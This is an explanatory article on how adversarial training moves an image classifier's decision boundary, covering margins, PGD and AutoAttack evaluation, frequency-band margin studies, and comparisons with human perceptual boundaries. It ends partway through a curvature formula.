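# How adversarial training moves a neural network's decision boundary, and how the result compares with human perception

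## What a decision boundary is and what adversarial training does to it

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers resistant to small input changes designed to cause errors. An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure tunes the weights on labelled images until the network labels them correctly. After ordinary training, a change too faint for a person to notice can still switch the network's answer. Adversarial training generates such changes during training and tunes the weights until the network labels the altered images correctly too.

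An image with n pixel values is a point in an n-dimensional space, called image space. A classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label, and the surfaces where regions meet make up its decision boundary. An ordinary network's boundary runs very close to almost every image, and adversarial training moves it farther away. People also have a boundary, which an experimenter can find by asking them to classify many images and locating where their answers change. It may differ from the network's, and experiments are needed to measure by how much.

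Most of those experiments use one of three image collections. MNIST holds greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, usually with 1,000 classes, some of them very narrow (hares and wood rabbits are separate classes).

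### Boundaries, margins and distances

A network computes one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, define the decision boundary as the set of images at which two classes tie for the highest score. From such an image, a small step in the right direction changes the answer. The margin of an image x is the size of the smallest change δ that takes it to the boundary:

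margin(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that x + δ lies on the boundary

The bars stand for a measure of size, and the choice of measure matters because two measures can disagree about which of two changes is bigger. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), each on a scale from 0 to 1. Shifting every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ distance of about 0.03 and an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7. Switching a single value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 on both measures. The first change is therefore much smaller by ℓ∞ but larger by ℓ2.

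The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to an image x. All the images within distance ε of x form the ε-ball around x (a cube under ℓ∞). If the network classifies x correctly, an adversarial example is any image in this ball that the network puts into a different class. Such examples therefore exist whenever the margin of x is smaller than ε.

Ordinary training produces small margins and keeps shrinking them. Mickisch and colleagues tracked the average margin during training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. It rose sharply during the first pass through the data and then fell, even while the error on new images was still falling. The decline was much smaller when they trained the same architectures adversarially. These margins are upper estimates, because nobody can compute the exact nearest boundary point in a large network.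 Mickisch and colleagues used an attack called DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the boundary as flat and steps onto it, so a closer boundary point may exist.

### Training on the worst nearby image

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a "hardly perceptible perturbation" could make a network misclassify an image, and that the same perturbation could fool a second network trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed this to the networks' linear behaviour, which lets thousands of tiny changes that all push the same way add up to a large one. They used this idea to build a fast one-step attack, and training on the examples it produced lowered a network's error on the MNIST test set.

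The method got its present form from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote it as two nested problems:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image and y for its label. The loss L is large when the network gives the label y little probability, and E is the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the change within the budget that makes the loss as large as possible. The trainer solves the outer problem by choosing weights that keep even this worst-case loss small.

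No formula gives the inner maximum, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. The search begins at a random point in the ε-ball. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which tells for every pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every value by a fixed step α in the harmful direction and clips any value that has strayed more than ε from the original:

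xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

with Π for the clipping. On CIFAR-10 they took seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. On MNIST they took 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3, on the scale from 0 to 1. After the last step the trainer updates the weights on the altered image, keeping the original label, and a new search begins on the next batch. The repetition matters. At large budgets, networks that had trained on the one-step attack fitted themselves to that attack and showed no resistance to PGD.

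PGD may fall well short of the true maximum, because the loss has many separate peaks inside the ball. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times on each of several images and found peaks of very similar height. This is decent evidence that gradient searches miss little, but other kinds of search might still find higher peaks.

The altered image x + δ starts out on the wrong side of the boundary, and the weight update trains the network to give it the label y. If the update succeeds, the boundary moves past x + δ, leaving it on the same side as x. Over many updates, the region for y grows until, ideally, it contains the whole ε-ball around x. Mądry and colleagues illustrate this with points that have squares drawn around them. A straight line can separate the points but still cut through the squares, so a boundary that avoids every square has to bend, which requires a network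 with more capacity.

In practice, a step of adversarial training can move the boundary away from some images and closer to others. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, define the boundary's speed relative to an image as the rate at which that image's margin grows. The speed is positive when the nearest boundary point is about to become correctly classified. They ran one step of adversarial training on a batch of CIFAR-10 images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and computed the speed for each image. Among the images with a margin still below 8/255, about 29% had a negative speed, meaning the boundary was moving closer to them even though the step had trained on them. This measures only one step on one batch, but the share was almost the same for two very different starting networks, one with no robustness and one already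 partly robust.

### Robust accuracy and how to measure it

A robust network is one that has gone through adversarial training, and a standard network is one that has trained only on unaltered images. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack within the budget. When robust accuracy is measured by running attacks, it is an upper limit, because a better attack might succeed where those failed. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

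PGD can overestimate a network's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute this to the fixed step size and the usual loss function. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to search in. Croce and Hein showed this by dividing all of a published CIFAR-10 network's scores by a constant. This did not move the decision boundary, but PGD began to find adversarial examples it had missed.

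Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, has since become the usual way to measure robust accuracy. It combines four attacks that need no tuning: two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes and different losses, a search for the nearest boundary point, and a random search that uses no gradients. For all but one of more than 50 published networks, Croce and Hein found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 of them it was lower by more than ten percentage points. The better step-size rule alone changed the results by only one to two points on average, so plain PGD is a tolerable guide for networks whose gradients are not hidden.

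The best CIFAR-10 result under AutoAttack is 74% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, reported in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Their network still led RobustBench, the public ranking, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). Robust networks also tend to lose some accuracy on clean images, as *VanillaBench* (2026) documents across architectures.

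### A worked example with strong and weak features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a toy problem in which the boundary's movement can be calculated by hand. The numbers below illustrate that problem and are not measurements from real images.

Every "image" has a label y, either +1 or −1, and 401 features. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The other 400 features are weak. Each is a random number with mean 0.2y and standard deviation 1, so any one of them predicts the label only slightly better than chance.

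The average of the weak features, though, has mean 0.2y and standard deviation 1/√400 = 0.05. Its mean is four standard deviations from zero, so its sign gives the right label 99.997% of the time. A standard classifier will therefore rely heavily on the weak features.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.4. Shifting all the weak features against the label moves their average from 0.2y to −0.2y, which is four standard deviations on the wrong side, and the accuracy of a classifier that uses this average falls to about 0.003%. The same attack can lower a strong feature of +1 to 0.6 at most, so the feature keeps its sign, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

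| Classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack (ℓ∞, 0.4) | Typical ℓ∞ distance to boundary | Typical ℓ2 distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.997% | 0.003% | 0.2 | 4 |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% | 1 | 1 |

Adversarial training takes the classifier from the first row to the second. During training the weak features always arrive with the attacker's shift, pointing the wrong way, and any weight on them raises the loss. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a linear classifier which minimises the adversarial loss ends with the accuracy of the strong feature against every budget below 1. The boundary of the averaging classifier runs parallel to the strong feature's axis, and the new one stands at right angles to that axis, so the boundary has turned by 90 degrees. (The best possible standard classifier would give the strong feature some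 weight as well. Measured from there, the turn is about 70 degrees.)

The last column of the table shows that adversarial training leaves a typical image five times as far from the boundary as before in ℓ∞ distance, which is the measure used to limit the perturbations during training. In ℓ2 distance, the image ends up only a quarter as far from the boundary as before.

Researchers disagree about how far the example carries over to flexible classifiers. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) consider classifiers that may take any shape. They prove that the best adversarial boundary then stays within a constant times ε of the best ordinary classifier's boundary where the latter is smooth, and within a constant times √ε where it may have corners. They describe the example of Tsipras and colleagues as a result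 about linear classifiers, which understates it, because Tsipras and colleagues also prove that any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this problem has at most 19% accuracy under the attack.

Both theorems can be true because their assumptions differ. Morris and colleagues assume that the data has a continuous density, but a feature that only takes the values +1 and −1 does not have one. Their constant also depends on the data and grows with the number of dimensions, so the bound is informative mainly when the budget is small, whereas in the example the budget is twice the typical margin.

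### Where people draw the line

One can search for a network's decision boundary by computation, but locating a person's requires asking them. The standard method is the forced choice, in which a person sees a picture briefly and picks one label from a fixed set. *Inducing representational change in the hippocampus through real-time neurofeedback*, a study of brain training, used a simple version in which participants saw 13 blends of a bed and a chair, each shown 12 times for one second. The experimenters fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of answers naming one object as its proportion in the blend grew. Such a curve gives the blend at which answers split evenly and how steeply the curve rises there.

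Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, compared people and networks on one such scale. They used an image generator to make 300 pictures between a duck (0) and a rabbit (1). Nineteen people judged each picture after seeing it for half a second, and eight ImageNet networks with ordinary training judged the same pictures. At a middle setting of the generator, people's answers split evenly at 0.48, while the networks' answers split evenly between 0.40 and 0.46. Most people therefore saw a duck in some pictures that the networks classified as rabbits. The halfway mark only reflects how the generator mixes the two words, so it isn't a standard for where the boundary should be, but the gap between people and networks does not depend on it.

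Judging by its average slope, the human curve rises from 25% "rabbit" to 75% over a little under a tenth of the duck–rabbit scale. Most of the networks had steeper curves, but this comparison is less reliable than the comparison of positions, because for most of the slopes the published confidence interval does not contain the published estimate. A network's curve is also partly an artefact. An ordinary classifier gives the same answer every time it sees the same picture, so Hu and colleagues had to draw random answers in proportion to the network's probabilities to get a curve.

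People's answers vary from one look to the next and from one person to another. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 judgments on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, about 51 for each image, with ten labels to choose from and no time limit. People disagreed on some images, and a conventional label keeps only the most common answer. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, looked for images that people would disagree on. They generated nearly 20,000 digit-like images close to networks' decision boundaries and asked 246 people, "What number is this image?" The answers varied on more than half of the images. Each image received only about six answers, so the split on any one of them is a rough estimate. Ordinary digits would produce far less disagreement.

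The human boundary is the set of images at which people's majority answer changes from one class to another. It is surrounded by a band of images in which a sizeable minority sees something else. The band's width depends partly on the experimenter's choices. Longer viewing, different labels or a different rule for counting agreement may change the result. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) accepted a new human label only when more than 70% of labellers agreed on it. They also allowed for images that show no digit, an answer that a network with ten classes cannot give.

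### What the objective takes for granted

The training objective includes none of this human variation. It limits δ by a pixel distance and keeps the label y of the unaltered image x. Nobody shows x + δ to a person to ask what it is.

Adversarial training uses pixel distance as a proxy for human perception. Mądry and colleagues chose the ε-ball to capture "perceptual similarity" and left fuller notions of similarity to future research. Tsipras and colleagues expected robust networks to agree better with human vision because people do not react to such small changes either. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the website LessWrong, Zack M. Davis (2024) states the strongest form of this hope, that a robust classifier should change its answer only where a person would. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai points out that the standard method assumes every image within a certain distance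 of a labelled one has the same label.

Where that assumption holds, pushing the boundary outwards corrects real mistakes. But if the ε-ball crosses the human boundary, the same push moves the network's boundary past the point where people would label the image differently. Bartoldson and colleagues found attacked CIFAR-10 images that no longer fit their original labels. The objective doesn't directly constrain the boundary outside the balls, where its position depends on the architecture and the rest of the data. The formula therefore doesn't determine whether adversarial training brings a network's boundary closer to the human one. Finding out requires measuring where the trained boundary lies and asking people about the images on either side of it.

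## In which directions the boundary moves

An image's margin can grow even if the boundary moves away from it along some directions and hardly moves along others. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured the margin along separate sets of directions, in networks with and without adversarial training. They found that the margin grows most along directions in which adversarial training had hardly moved the training images.

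### Measuring the margin along chosen directions

The method restricts the search for the boundary. The experimenter picks a subspace S, which is a set of directions together with all their combinations, and looks for the smallest change inside it that alters the network's answer:

margin in S = min ‖δ‖₂ such that δ lies in S and x + δ gets a different answer from x

For a linear classifier, whose boundary is the flat surface w · x = 0, the solution is exact:

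margin in S = |w · x| / ‖P w‖₂

Here w is the classifier's weight vector and P w is the part of w that lies in S. The less weight the classifier puts on the directions in S, the farther away the boundary is along them.

A deep network's boundary is curved, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured margins with DeepFool, which treats the boundary as flat at each step, and they kept every step inside S. PGD was unsuitable because it does not search for the smallest change that crosses the boundary. They also let pixel values leave the range from 0 to 1, so some of the largest margins may be distances to points that are not displayable images.

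They first tried the method on artificial data where the right answer is known. Each data point has 100 coordinates. One direction carries the label, with one value for each class, and the other 99 contain only random noise. A random rotation then mixes the coordinates, so the informative direction doesn't coincide with any single input. They trained a network with ten hidden layers on 10,000 such points, and a linear classifier for comparison. The median margins were as follows:

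| Directions searched | Deep network | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The informative direction | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The 99 noise directions together | 12.4 | 38.3 |
| Three random directions within the noise | 102 | 193 |
| Three random directions out of all 100 | 27.9 | 12.1 |

The network's boundary is about five times as far away in the noise directions as in the informative one. (The published formula places the classes at +5 and −5, while a median of 2.5 fits classes at +2.5 and −2.5. The comparison between directions is the same either way.) A classifier that ignored the noise would have an infinite margin in the noise directions. The linear classifier's margin there is finite too, because in any finite sample some of the noise correlates with the labels by chance.

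The last two rows are relevant to real images, where nobody knows the informative directions in advance. Three directions drawn at random from all 100 overlap slightly with the informative one, which is enough to reduce the network's margin from 102 to 28. A poor choice of directions can therefore hide the difference between near and far boundaries. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues searched random subspaces on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found about the same margin in all of them.

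### Bands of image frequency

For real images, the experimenters chose directions by frequency. They used the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a weighted sum of fixed wave patterns. The lowest-frequency pattern is a uniform grey. The next ones vary slowly across the picture and carry broad shapes and shading, while the highest alternate from one pixel to the next and carry fine detail. The patterns are at right angles to one another in image space, so the amount of one can change without affecting the others. A subspace in these experiments is a block of neighbouring patterns, 8 by 8 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and usually 16 by 16 for ImageNet. The experimenters moved the block from the lowest frequencies to the highest and measured the margin at each step.

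In standard networks for MNIST and ImageNet, the margin was small at low frequencies and large at high ones. In standard CIFAR-10 networks, the margin was much more even across frequencies, which suggests that they use information from the whole range. Several architectures showed the same pattern when trained on the same dataset.

That pattern could still come from something all the networks share, such as their convolutional layers, which process small patches of an image. To check, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reversed the order of the frequencies in every picture, moving the content of the slowest waves to the fastest and vice versa, and trained new networks on the results. A network trained on reversed ImageNet reached 68.1% accuracy, against 76.2% for the same architecture on ordinary photographs. The margins also reversed for MNIST and ImageNet, though the new curves were not exact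 mirror images. There was little to reverse on CIFAR-10. The data therefore strongly affects where the boundary is near.

A filtering experiment tested whether a small margin marks information that the network uses. A network was trained on CIFAR-10 images with the upper half of the frequencies removed in both dimensions. It had very large margins in the missing frequencies but classified 89.7% of the original test images correctly, compared with 93.0% for a network trained on the original images. The network trained on the originals classified only 27.5% of filtered images correctly, because it had boundaries in the high frequencies and deleting that content moved images across them.

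Such boundaries also disappear quickly. When the experimenters trained a finished CIFAR-10 network for a few more passes on filtered images, the high-frequency margins grew as if the network had never seen fine detail. In a related test, a network trained on low-frequency and high-frequency versions of CIFAR-10 together classified 57% of the high-frequency images correctly. After further training on the low-frequency images alone, it fell to 10%, which is chance level. Training on both again brought it back to 59%. The old boundaries vanished because classifying the training images no longer required them, even though nothing in the low-frequency images contradicted them.

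### What adversarial training changes

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then repeated the band-by-band measurement on robust networks trained against PGD, with ℓ2 budgets of 2 for MNIST, 1 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet. Margins were larger than in the standard networks, and on all three datasets they increased most in the high frequencies. The robust CIFAR-10 network lacked the nearby high-frequency boundaries of the standard one.

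During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, however, the perturbations that produced this change had nearly all their energy (the sum of squared changes) in the low frequencies. On ImageNet, the standard network's high-frequency margin was already much larger than the training budget, so no attack within the budget could have reached the boundary through those frequencies alone. Adversarial training still moved the boundary much farther away in those directions.

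The reversed images again served as a control. On reversed CIFAR-10, the perturbations moved to the high frequencies, and the robust network's margins also reversed. The effect therefore follows the images' content when that content is moved to different frequencies.

Other researchers have found the same preference for low frequencies with different methods. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, combined the low frequencies of one image with the high frequencies of another and varied the cutoff between them. Robust CIFAR-10 networks switched to the low-frequency image's label at a lower cutoff than standard networks did, so they needed less of that image's content to recognise it. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ImageNet ResNet-50 networks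 that differed only in training. The adversarially trained ones could recognise almost nothing in images with the low frequencies removed.

Later work also supports the difference between datasets. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, concluded that the frequencies of adversarial examples depend on the dataset rather than falling in a fixed part of the spectrum. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) similarly found that attacks on a standard ImageNet network contained less high-frequency change than attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network. The ImageNet network was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, so the architecture may explain part of that gap.

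Most of this later work measures the frequency spectrum of an unrestricted attack rather than the margin within each frequency band. The spectrum describes the perturbation that reaches a single nearby boundary point, and it does not give the distance to the boundary in bands that the attack did not change. It can therefore support the finding that robust networks rely on low frequencies, but it cannot confirm how far the boundary moved in the high ones.

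### Why a shift in one direction can remove a boundary in another

A boundary has to separate all the training points, and usually many different surfaces can do this. A small shift of the points can lead training to a different one, and the distance to the boundary may then change most in a direction along which no point moved.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues built a second artificial dataset to show this. It again has 100 dimensions, 98 of them noise, but now either of the remaining two directions is enough to tell the classes apart:

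- Along direction A, one class sits at +ε and the other at −ε. (In this dataset ε is the size of the feature, not an attacker's budget.) One flat boundary at zero separates them, but for small ε it lies very close to every point.
- Along direction B, the classes alternate at intervals of 10, in twelve clusters. Separating them takes eleven boundaries, each of which can lie 5 away from the nearest points.

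The network used direction B and was almost insensitive to A when ε was below 0.2, and it used only A when ε was above 0.5. Every network classified the test points perfectly, and new random starting weights did not change the outcome. Raising ε from 0.2 to 0.5 moves each point by only 0.3 along A, which is enough to remove the eleven boundaries across B.

The new solution is simpler but much more fragile, with a margin of at most about 0.5 instead of about 5. Training evidently doesn't maximize the margin. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conjecture that it tends to produce regions in which straight lines can connect points of the same class. When ε is very small, such regions are hard to form with a boundary across A. Once ε is large enough, they become easy to form and the solution switches. This explanation fits the result, but they did not test it separately, and they leave open whether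 other tendencies could cause the same jump.

Adversarial training can push such a system the other way. Suppose ε is 0.6 and an attacker may move each point by 1. The attacker can move every point across the boundary on A, so A becomes useless for training, and the network has to rely on B, where an attack of size 1 does no harm. The same thing happens in the example with strong and weak features, where the attack makes the weak features misleading. The formula for flat boundaries also shows a side effect. If training cuts the weights in some band to a tenth while the score w · x stays about the same, the margin in that band grows tenfold, whether or not any training image moved there.

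It is less clear how closely CIFAR-10 follows this pattern. Attacks concentrate their energy in the directions where the boundary is nearest. Once a network has no nearby boundary in the high frequencies, attacks on it should contain little high-frequency energy, so the low-frequency perturbations may be partly a consequence of the large high-frequency margin. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that low frequencies dominated the perturbations throughout training, but they recorded them only once per pass through the training images. They could have missed a short phase within the first pass in which high-frequency attacks removed the high-frequency boundaries. The artificial dataset shows that a small shift can have this kind of effect, but it doesn't predict which features a network will stop using.

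A further experiment shows that altering a few training images can move the boundary near them. The experimenters took a CIFAR-10 network with 90% test accuracy and picked 100 of its 50,000 training images at random. They replaced each with its DeepFool adversarial example, kept the original label and continued training. Test accuracy stayed at 90%. Around the 100 altered images, the boundary moved far away in the direction of the original perturbation, but it changed much less around 1,000 unaltered images. So a few images can keep the boundary in place, and altering them lets it move, mostly nearby. Adversarial training alters every image, which may be why its effect on the high frequencies appears across the whole test set.

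### The frequencies people use

If people ignore fine detail when they recognise objects, removing the high-frequency boundaries brings a network closer to human perception. Vision scientists test which frequencies people use by adding noise to one band at a time. The noise makes a picture unrecognisable if it falls in a band that people depend on, and otherwise has little effect.

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, gave this test to 14 people and 76 networks. The task was to sort grey, low-contrast ImageNet photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and keyboard, with no time limit. The noise came in seven bands, from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image, where a cycle is one light-dark alternation across the picture. For each band, they measured the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%.

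People relied on a narrow band of frequencies. The curve fitted to their pooled answers was one octave wide (an octave is a doubling of frequency) and centred near 40 cycles per image. The networks' bands were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide, so noise at frequencies that did not affect people's answers could still cause a network to make errors.

The width of the human band is better established than its position. In *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream*, Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues (2026) fitted a different model to the same 14 people's answers and found a band 1.5 octaves wide, centred between about 14 and 19 cycles per image. They also scanned the brains of ten other people who looked at noisy pictures, and tried to identify the pictured object from the scans. Noise interfered with identification over a band about two octaves wide in every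 visual area they examined. Both analyses make people's band narrower than a typical network's, but their estimates of its centre differ by more than an octave.

Researchers dispute whether adversarial training narrows or widens a network's band. The 2023 experiment found that it widens the band, making the network less like people. That result depends on weakly trained networks. According to the main text, the network with an ℓ2 budget of 1 has the widest band, but an appendix lists it, along with those trained at 3 and 5, among the networks that scored below 50% even without noise and so could not be tested. The robust ImageNet network in the margin experiments had a budget of 3. The link between wider bands and greater robustness also disappeared when Subramanian and colleagues measured robustness with a weaker, more common attack.

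Gavrikov and Keuper changed the test to include networks with strong adversarial training, which the earlier test had to leave out. They measured each network's loss of accuracy relative to its own score without noise, and used the full ImageNet validation set with all 1,000 classes. In this version, adversarially trained networks clustered at the narrowest bandwidths. This is the better evidence for strong adversarial training, but no people took the altered test, so its bandwidths cannot be compared directly with the human bandwidth of 1 to 1.5 octaves. Robust networks appear to move closer to people in the width of the frequency band they use, but nobody has yet shown that they end up with the same band.

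Adding noise and removing frequencies also lead to different conclusions about which frequencies people use. In *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*, people without any practice recognised heavily blurred pictures fairly well in a ten-category task, while a network trained on ordinary images did very poorly. People can therefore manage with low frequencies alone, even though low-frequency noise does little to impair their recognition when the rest of the picture is clear. A robust network's reliance on low frequencies resembles this ability to manage with them alone, but the network may not tolerate noise at the frequencies where people do.

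### Where frequency stops explaining robustness

The evidence is mixed on whether blurring away high frequencies is enough to make a network robust. Li and colleagues put a fixed blurring layer in front of a CIFAR-10 network and found that it took larger perturbations to fool. On ImageNet, the relation between frequency preference and resistance to ordinary image damage was looser, and they suggest that some robust features of larger pictures are not purely low-frequency. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) argues that removing high frequencies does not make a network robust, since an attacker can search the low ones. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) supports this for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. PGD attacks on these models remained highly effective when restricted to particular frequency bands.

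Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) raise the most direct objection in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They began with networks whose training had also rewarded similarity to human brain recordings, which makes networks somewhat more robust. Across these networks, robustness correlated with reliance on the band from 28 to 56 cycles per image (a rank correlation of 0.98) and with reliance on very low frequencies. They then tried to produce each kind of reliance directly. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the positions of the waves outside a chosen band, which destroys the shapes there and leaves the band itself intact.

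The networks came to rely on the chosen bands. Those steered towards 28 to 56 cycles became less robust, and stronger steering reduced their robustness further. Those steered towards low frequencies became slightly more robust at best, although their preferences had shifted much further than those of the brain-guided networks. Steering towards both bands at once also reduced robustness. Shao and colleagues conclude that a change in frequency preference is probably a by-product of learning more human-like features.

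This weakens the idea that a frequency preference causes robustness, but it does not undermine the margin measurements. None of the steered networks were adversarially trained, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues treat frequency as a convenient set of directions that happens to match the features networks use fairly well. The choice of band is also a problem, because the range from 28 to 56 cycles comes from the 2023 estimate of human vision. If the centre lies between 14 and 19 cycles, as in the 2026 analysis, most of the human band falls below 28 cycles, where the experiment did not steer networks.

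Frequency is also a poor guide to which images belong to which class, since two networks could use exactly the same band and still divide cats from dogs differently. People did not label the perturbed images in the margin experiments, so the results don't show whether a margin has grown to match human perception or has grown too far, a problem called excessive invariance. The distinction matters most at low frequencies, where the robust network keeps its nearest boundaries and where changes to an image can alter the broad shapes that people recognise.

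## The boundary's shape and the loss of accuracy on ordinary images

Adversarial training makes a network agree with people less than ordinary training does on unaltered test images, whose labels came from people. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, trained one large architecture both ways on CIFAR-10. It classified 95.3% of the test images correctly after ordinary training and 84.9% after their version of adversarial training, so mistakes roughly tripled on pictures that people mostly recognise without effort.

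Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images partly because the network stops using features that are predictive but easily reversed, as in the example with strong and weak features. That example has a single flat boundary, but a deep network's boundary can bend. Researchers have therefore also studied whether the lost accuracy comes from the boundary's shape and from how far training pushes it away from particular images.

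### Ordinary error and boundary error

Zhang and colleagues start from an exact piece of bookkeeping:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

Ordinary error is the share of unaltered images the network gets wrong. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, so an attack can change its answer. The two add up exactly to the error under attack, because images the network already gets wrong count as errors without any attack.

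Out of 1,000 test images, a standard network might misclassify 50 and have the other 950 within ε of its boundary. Its robust error is then 5% + 95% = 100%. A robust network might misclassify 150 and have 300 of the remaining 850 within ε, for a robust error of 15% + 30% = 45%. The robust network withstands attack on 550 images, compared with none for the standard network, but it makes 100 more mistakes when nobody is attacking.

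The training method that Zhang and colleagues derived from this sum, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term:

min over θ of E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's output for the image x. The first term is small when the network assigns the unaltered image its label y. The second term does not depend on y. It is small when an attack hardly changes the network's output, whatever that output is. The weight 1/λ sets how much accuracy on ordinary images the trainer will give up for stability.

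Zhang and colleagues varied this weight on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network, a ResNet-18, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). They attacked the results with 20 steps of PGD. Subtracting ordinary error from robust error gives the boundary error:

| Weight 1/λ | Ordinary error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 64.8% | 73.5% |
| 1 | 13.0% | 42.3% | 55.3% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 31.1% | 49.4% |

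As the weight rises, the model gains less robust accuracy for each point of ordinary accuracy it loses. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers ordinary accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers ordinary accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6. The boundary errors are lower limits because they are measured with attacks. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, ordinary accuracy falls by only a quarter of a point over the same range of weights, probably because the task is easier.

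Whether a classifier can minimize both ordinary and robust error depends on the data. Zhang and colleagues give an example where it can't. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into strips of width ε and alternate the labels from strip to strip. A classifier that follows the strips makes no ordinary errors, but its robust error is 100% because every point lies within ε of a strip with the other label. A classifier that labels every point positive is wrong on half the interval, with or without an attack, and no classifier has a lower robust error.

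In common image datasets, however, the classes usually lie more than 2ε apart, according to a 2020 finding by Yang and colleagues cited in *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026). Balls of radius ε around images of different classes then do not overlap, so some classifier could be both accurate and robust on those images. This makes it hard to blame the lost accuracy on the dataset alone, but known methods may still be unable to find such a classifier from 50,000 training images.

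### A flatter surface near the images

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) compared the shape of the boundary before and after adversarial training. They started with ResNet-18 networks already trained on ordinary images from CIFAR-10 or SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and trained them for 10 or 20 more passes on DeepFool adversarial examples. This let them separate the effect of the adversarial examples from the other effects of training a network from scratch.

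Researchers drew slices through image space, each containing a test image, the direction perpendicular to the nearby boundary, and one random direction. After adversarial training, the boundary was farther from the image and visibly flatter.

A few slices show only a small part of a 3,072-dimensional space, so they also measured the curvature of the loss, the rate at which its slope changes as the image changes. They estimated it at 100 random test images, along every independent direction. They compared slopes a short but finite distance apart, because changes in slope over distances much smaller than an attack would be irrelevant. The average curvature fell sharply on both datasets.

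High curvature helps an attacker because the loss climbs faster the farther the attack goes. Suppose the loss must rise by c before the answer changes, its slope at the image is g, and its curvature is ν. Along a single direction, the distance to the boundary is then

distance = (g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

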